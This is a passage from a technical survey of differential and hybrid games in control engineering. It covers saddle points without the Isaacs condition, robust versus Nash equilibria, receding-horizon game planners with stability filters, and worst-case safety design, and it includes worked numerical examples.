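As in the matching game with free switches, whoever called last would win. The two sides of the jump condition are therefore V(x + 1) and V(x − 1), which differ if V rises with x. So there is no saddle point in pure (non-random) strategies.

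Switches are prone to this problem. Pan and Zhu point out that a standard way to guarantee the Isaacs condition is to make the payoff convex in the controller's input and concave in the adversary's, with each input ranging over a convex set. A two-position switch has no intermediate positions, so its set of inputs is not convex, although the set of probabilities over the two positions is convex.

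There are three common remedies. Differential game logic fixes the order of moves. Tomlin and colleagues favour the adversary by letting it see the controller's choice. Other researchers let the players randomise. *Value Function of Differential Games without Isaacs Conditions* (2012) shows that every differential game of the type it studies has a value once both players may randomise, and *Value in mixed strategies for zero-sum stochastic differential games without Isaacs condition* (2014) extends this to systems with random noise. *Zero-sum stochastic differential games without the Isaacs condition* (2016) instead uses a coin toss at every moment to decide which player sees the other's input.

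The table applies these rules to the calling game and to the earlier flow x' = (u − d)², where u and d both lie between −1 and 1.

| Rule | Average change in x per jump | Growth rate of x in the flow |
|---|---|---|
| The controller sees the adversary's choice | −1 | 0 |
| The adversary sees the controller's choice | +1 | 1 |
| A fair coin decides who sees the other's choice | 0 | 0.5 |
| Neither sees the other's choice, and both may randomise | 0 | 1 |

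Randomising helps the controller in the calling game but not in the flow, where the adversary can pick 1 or −1 with equal probability. The controller's best reply is then u = 0, which still gives a rate of 1.

A fixed order of moves gives a valid guarantee only if the real players move in that order. Assuming the order that favours the adversary is always valid, but can be very pessimistic. Suppose the calling game starts at x = 0 and the controller loses if x reaches 20. Under the pessimistic order, the controller loses after 20 jumps. Randomising can make a safety failure unlikely for a limited time, but cannot rule one out. If the controller calls at random and the adversary cannot predict the calls, the chance of losing within 100 jumps is only about 5 per cent. But x then follows a random walk, which eventually reaches any level, so the controller loses with probability 1 if the game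 never ends.

The table's results on randomised play concern flows. Leudo and Sanfelice leave randomised strategies for general hybrid games to future work. FlipDyn and the two-layer game of Pan and Zhu allow players to randomise over mode changes, but in more specialised models.

### Missing conditions for a solution to exist

Leudo and Sanfelice report that no theorem yet guarantees from the data of a hybrid game that a solution exists. They expect such a theorem to require some regularity, as existence theorems in optimal control do.

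A one-player example shows what regularity can mean. A controller tries to reach its goal as quickly as possible, and it may jump there once a clock x, which starts at 0, satisfies a guard. If the guard is x > 2, there is no best strategy, because the controller can always improve by jumping slightly closer to 2. If the guard is x ≥ 2, jumping at exactly 2 is best. With two players, repairing guards in this way is not enough. The calling game has no pure saddle point, even though its guards cause no such problem.

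A game can also have a solution that the theorem of Leudo and Sanfelice does not cover. Suppose a player moves a point by x' = u, with u between −1 and 1, and wants to get from a starting point between −1 and 1 to either end as quickly as possible. The best strategy is to go to the nearer end at full speed, so the shortest time from x is V(x) = 1 − |x|. V has a kink at 0, but the theorem requires a smooth V.

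Viscosity solutions can have kinks, and researchers have used them to prove that many switching and impulse games have a value. *Infinite dimensional differential games with hybrid controls* (2007) proves this, under an Isaacs condition, for games in which both players steer and switch and the minimising player can also make the state jump. Yong's earlier result also assumed that one player's minimum switching cost is below the minimum impulse cost, and that the net switching cost around a loop of modes is never zero.

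Linear dynamics with quadratic costs are easier, because whether an equilibrium exists often comes down to solving a matrix equation and checking signs. A single matrix condition is enough for linear control problems with jumps, but *Optimal Control and Dissipativity of Linear Hermitian Matrix-Valued Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains that a game also needs a separate check of the saddle shape, because the cost must curve upward in one player's input and downward in the other's.

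As in the earlier linear games, a solution can disappear when the penalty on the adversary's effort is too small. In the scalar example, lowering the weight on d² from 4 to 1.1 raises P from 3.10 to 22.5, and at 1 or below no positive P exists. Finding this threshold takes one line of algebra here, but there is no general method for hybrid games, or even for some games without jumps. For linear games with several players and an infinite horizon, *Bridging Finite and Infinite-Horizon Nash Equilibria in Linear Quadratic Games* reports sufficient conditions for a Nash equilibrium only when the state is a single number.

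### Playing against the wrong opponent

A zero-sum saddle point protects the controller even if the adversary doesn't play optimally. In the scalar example with the weight of 4, the rule u = −3.10x guarantees that

∫ (x² + u²) dt ≤ 3.10x₀² + 4 ∫ d² dt

for every disturbance d. The controller's own cost can therefore exceed 3.10x₀² by at most four times the adversary's effort.

How much performance this protection gives up depends on how strong an adversary the designer assumes. Without a disturbance, the rule's cost is 2.53x₀², compared with 2.41x₀² for the best rule that ignores the adversary. With the weight of 1.1, the guarantee is tighter for large disturbances, but the cost without a disturbance is 11.8x₀², almost five times the minimum.

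A Nash equilibrium gives no protection of this kind. Velasevic, Lanzetti and Mazumdar (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control*, illustrate this with two players who share the task of controlling

xₖ₊₁ = 1.05xₖ + u₁ + u₂.

Each player's objective penalizes its own input at every step and the size of x at the end. For most of a long game, both push just hard enough to shrink x by about 1.6 per cent per step. If one player stopped pushing while the other kept to its equilibrium rule, x would grow by about 1.7 per cent per step. At these rates, over 100 steps x would grow to 5.3 times its starting value instead of shrinking to 0.19 times.

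Velasevic and colleagues propose an equilibrium concept that lies between Nash equilibrium and worst-case control. Each player plans against an imaginary adversary who chooses the other players' inputs. The adversary tries to raise the player's cost, but is penalized by m times the squared distance between its inputs and those the others' equilibrium strategies prescribe. If m is very large, the penalty keeps the adversary from deviating, and the result is the Nash equilibrium. If m shrinks to zero and a direct penalty still limits the adversary's inputs, the result is ordinary worst-case control.

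If each player's worst-case problem has a solution and m is small enough, the infinite-horizon linear game has an equilibrium, which the players can find by repeatedly computing best replies. It is the only equilibrium in linear rules within a certain range.

In one simulation, five nodes form a star, and each tries to bring its own state to 5 at low cost. The table shows the central node's cost under two rules, both when its neighbours cooperate and when two of them turn hostile.

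| Central node's rule | All neighbours follow the equilibrium | Two neighbours turn hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 2.45 | 19.70 |
| Robust rule | 4.51 | 9.18 |

From these figures, the robust rule has the lower expected cost if the chance of an attack is above about 16 per cent. But the test favours the robust rule, because the hostile neighbours behave exactly like the adversary the rule was designed against.

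In a second, more neutral test, two players jointly steer x to zero, and one of them has a random constant added to its input. Over 100,000 runs, the robust rule lowered the other player's median cost from 5.18 to 4.40 and the 95th percentile from 43.7 to 33.0, but raised the 5th percentile from 0.07 to 0.65.

Robustness can also help when nobody misbehaves. In a simulated market where four firms compete on quantity, moderate robustness raised each firm's return from 46.3 to 53.0. The firms produced less to protect themselves against a flooded market, which kept the price up. Further robustness reduced the return to 48.5. All the evidence comes from simulations of linear systems without mode switches.

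In security, real opponents may differ from the model in other ways. In *Game Theory and Distributed Systems Security*, Bagchi, Chan and colleagues (2022) report on discussions among researchers at a meeting of the US National Science Foundation. They note that people tend to give unlikely events too much weight, that defenders and attackers have different information, and that it is often hard to tell a broken component from a compromised one. The report contains no experiments, so it doesn't measure the effect of these problems. Wrong assumptions about an opponent can change the outcome of a game. In FlipDyn, for example, the controller defends just often enough to make the attacker indifferent, so an attacker with lower costs than the controller assumed would attack every time.

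### Planners that keep recomputing

Solving a whole game in advance often takes too much computation, so many planners use a receding horizon. At every step, the planner computes an equilibrium for the next few steps, carries out only the first move, then repeats from the new state. The resulting sequence of moves may not be an equilibrium of the whole game, and may not even keep the system stable.

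Suppose xₖ₊₁ = 0.9xₖ + u₁ + u₂, so x shrinks when both inputs are zero. Each player plans one step ahead and wants its own input to equal 8 per cent of x, so player i minimises (uᵢ − 0.08x)². Both players meet their targets exactly at every step. With one such player, x would shrink by 2 per cent per step, but with two it grows by 6 per cent.

With a single controller, designers often prove stability by showing that the optimal cost falls over time. Tatarenko and Bemporad (2026) explain in *Stability Filters for Receding-Horizon Games* that this argument generally fails with several players, because each has a different cost. The exception is a potential game, where a single function captures every player's incentive to change strategy. Patra, Jain and Hota (2026) use this exception in *Robust Receding Horizon Games with Additive Uncertainty* to study linear games in which each player tracks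 a target under bounded disturbances. In these games, the planner always has a feasible next move, and every player's state converges to a neighbourhood of an equilibrium.

Tatarenko and Bemporad instead add a filter that works without a potential. They choose a quadratic function V that measures distance from a steady state and require V to shrink by a fixed factor at each step. If the computed equilibrium meets this requirement, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the nearest set of inputs that does.

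In the example with two players, suppose the filter requires x to shrink by at least 5 per cent per step. It then cuts each input from 0.08x to 0.025x. A player could save 0.003x² by going back to its preferred input, so the filtered inputs are only an approximate equilibrium. The possible saving disappears as x approaches 0. Tatarenko and Bemporad prove this for the games they study, and also prove that the state converges exponentially. They also show that the possible saving can be larger when the filter moves the players away from a shared limit that was restricting them, such as a cap on their total input.

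In the three-player simulation, the filter intervened in the first six steps and then left the equilibrium unchanged. The proof assumes a linear system that is stable without inputs and has limits only on its inputs. It also assumes that the filter can override every player, which an opponent would not accept. For a hybrid system, V would also have to shrink across mode switches.

Jumps create a further difficulty, because the benefit of a jump may come after the planning horizon ends. In the two-mode example with T at least 1, the controller can win from any x above 1 in mode A by jumping to B, where x recovers. Suppose a planner maximises x at the end of a horizon of h seconds against the worst disturbance. Staying in A lowers the predicted x by h, while jumping lowers it by 1 and then raises it by h. The planner therefore jumps only if h is more than 0.5 seconds. With a shorter horizon,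 it stays in A and loses from every start, although each of its decisions is optimal over that horizon.

The game that players solve when planning can also leave out the event that ends the actual game. In *Hierarchical Defense in Leader-Defender-Attacker Games* (2026), players repeatedly solve a game of fixed length. A capture ends the chase but does not shorten the planned game, so the paper claims an equilibrium only for the fixed-length game, not for one that ends at capture.

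Games with discrete choices often have several equilibria, and players may pick different ones, as the two central banks could. For example, two robots that meet in a corridor can pass each other if both keep right or both keep left. If their planners pick different equilibria, the robots block each other, and if both replan and change sides, they block each other again.

*Learning Dynamic Games for Cooperative Iterative Tasks* (2026) addresses a similar choice in a planner that learns from repeated runs of a task. The planner stores the joint states that the players reached in earlier runs, along with each player's remaining cost from there. At each step, the players select one stored state to reach exactly N steps later. Each selection defines a separate game over the continuous inputs, and that game may have several equilibria. A cooperative rule picks both the stored state and the equilibrium.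 This resolves the choice for players who have agreed to cooperate, but an opponent has no reason to follow the rule.

### Whether worst-case design is enough

For safety alone, a designer can avoid most of these problems. The largest safe set exists whether or not there is a smooth V, and the controller can use any move that keeps the state in that set, without knowing what the opponent wants. Letting the adversary choose last removes the difficulty with simultaneous jumps. A filter like the one Borquez and colleagues built can then supervise any planner, including a learned one or one that keeps recomputing equilibria.

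However, worst-case design also depends on a model of the opponent, because the designer must set a bound on how strongly the opponent can act. If the bound is too low, the guarantee can fail, as it did for the four-legged robot. Raising the bound makes the guarantee more reliable but shrinks the safe set, which may become empty, as it did for the two aircraft when the other pilot could copy every change of height.

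Safety is also rarely the only aim, so designers still need a way to choose among the safe moves. When other people are involved, that choice is again a game. A filter can enforce safety while an equilibrium planner makes this choice, but whenever the filter overrides a move, it changes how the other players should respond. Tatarenko and Bemporad can bound how much a player would gain by deviating after such an override, but only for linear systems without jumps and a filter that enforces stability rather than safety.
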